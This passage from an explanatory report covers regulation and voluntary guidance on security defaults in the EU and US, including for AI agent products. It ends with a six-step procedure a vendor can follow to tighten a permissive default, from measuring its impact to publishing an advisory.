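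Reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and cover older products. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A vendor may therefore have to report a default that attackers are exploiting, even if it declined to give that default a CVE identifier.

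In the United States, CISA's Secure by Design initiative is voluntary. CISA wrote its main paper, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (October 2023), with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from several other countries. The paper recommends that manufacturers make products secure without extra configuration. It also suggests replacing guides on how to tighten a product's security with "loosening guides", which explain the risk of relaxing each setting. An agent vendor could write a loosening guide for its approval modes and network settings with little effort.

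CISA introduced a voluntary pledge for software companies in May 2024. Signatories promised to work towards goals that include fewer default passwords and better vulnerability records. The pledge doesn't set defaults for AI agents.

Governments have also started to address agents directly. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked the public for information on securing AI agent systems. The request imposes no duties on vendors, and private companies can normally choose whether to follow NIST's guidance. For now, a US vendor that keeps a permissive default is more likely to face pressure from customers than from a rule written for agents.

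### A procedure for changing a default

This procedure applies when the vendor has time to prepare. If attackers are already exploiting the default, the vendor should protect users first, even if that causes more disruption.

1. **Measure use.** Run the proposed default without enforcing it and record what it would block. Suppose it would stop 5% of runs, and four fifths of those only add labels to issues. A separate permission for labelling would reduce the affected share to 1%. The vendor should tell users what it records and avoid collecting their code or prompts.
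2. **Correct example files.** Update the documentation, templates and sample workflows before changing the product, so that new users don't copy the old setting. Search public repositories for existing copies and contact their maintainers.
3. **Announce the change.** Give a date, the affected versions and the errors that people will see. Put the notice inside the product too, since many users don't read a vendor's blog. Include existing installations in the plan, or explain how an administrator can switch them over and stop new projects from inheriting the old value.
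4. **Offer a narrow opt-out.** Let a user restore the old behaviour for one folder or workflow file without restoring it everywhere. Give the option a name that reviewers can search for and, where possible, an expiry date. Project settings shouldn't be able to turn it on for someone who has just copied a repository.
5. **Publish an advisory.** State the old and new behaviour, which versions have each, and whether the vendor knows of any attacks. Tell users how to check their own configuration and whether they need to replace credentials. Request a CVE identifier if the default meets the programme's rules, and explain the decision if it doesn't.
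6. **Measure again.** Count old and new installations separately, because a growing product can make the average look safer while its first users remain exposed. Check how many people opted out and how much access they restored. If most of them did so for the same job, the vendor should build a narrower permission for that job and then tighten the opt-out.
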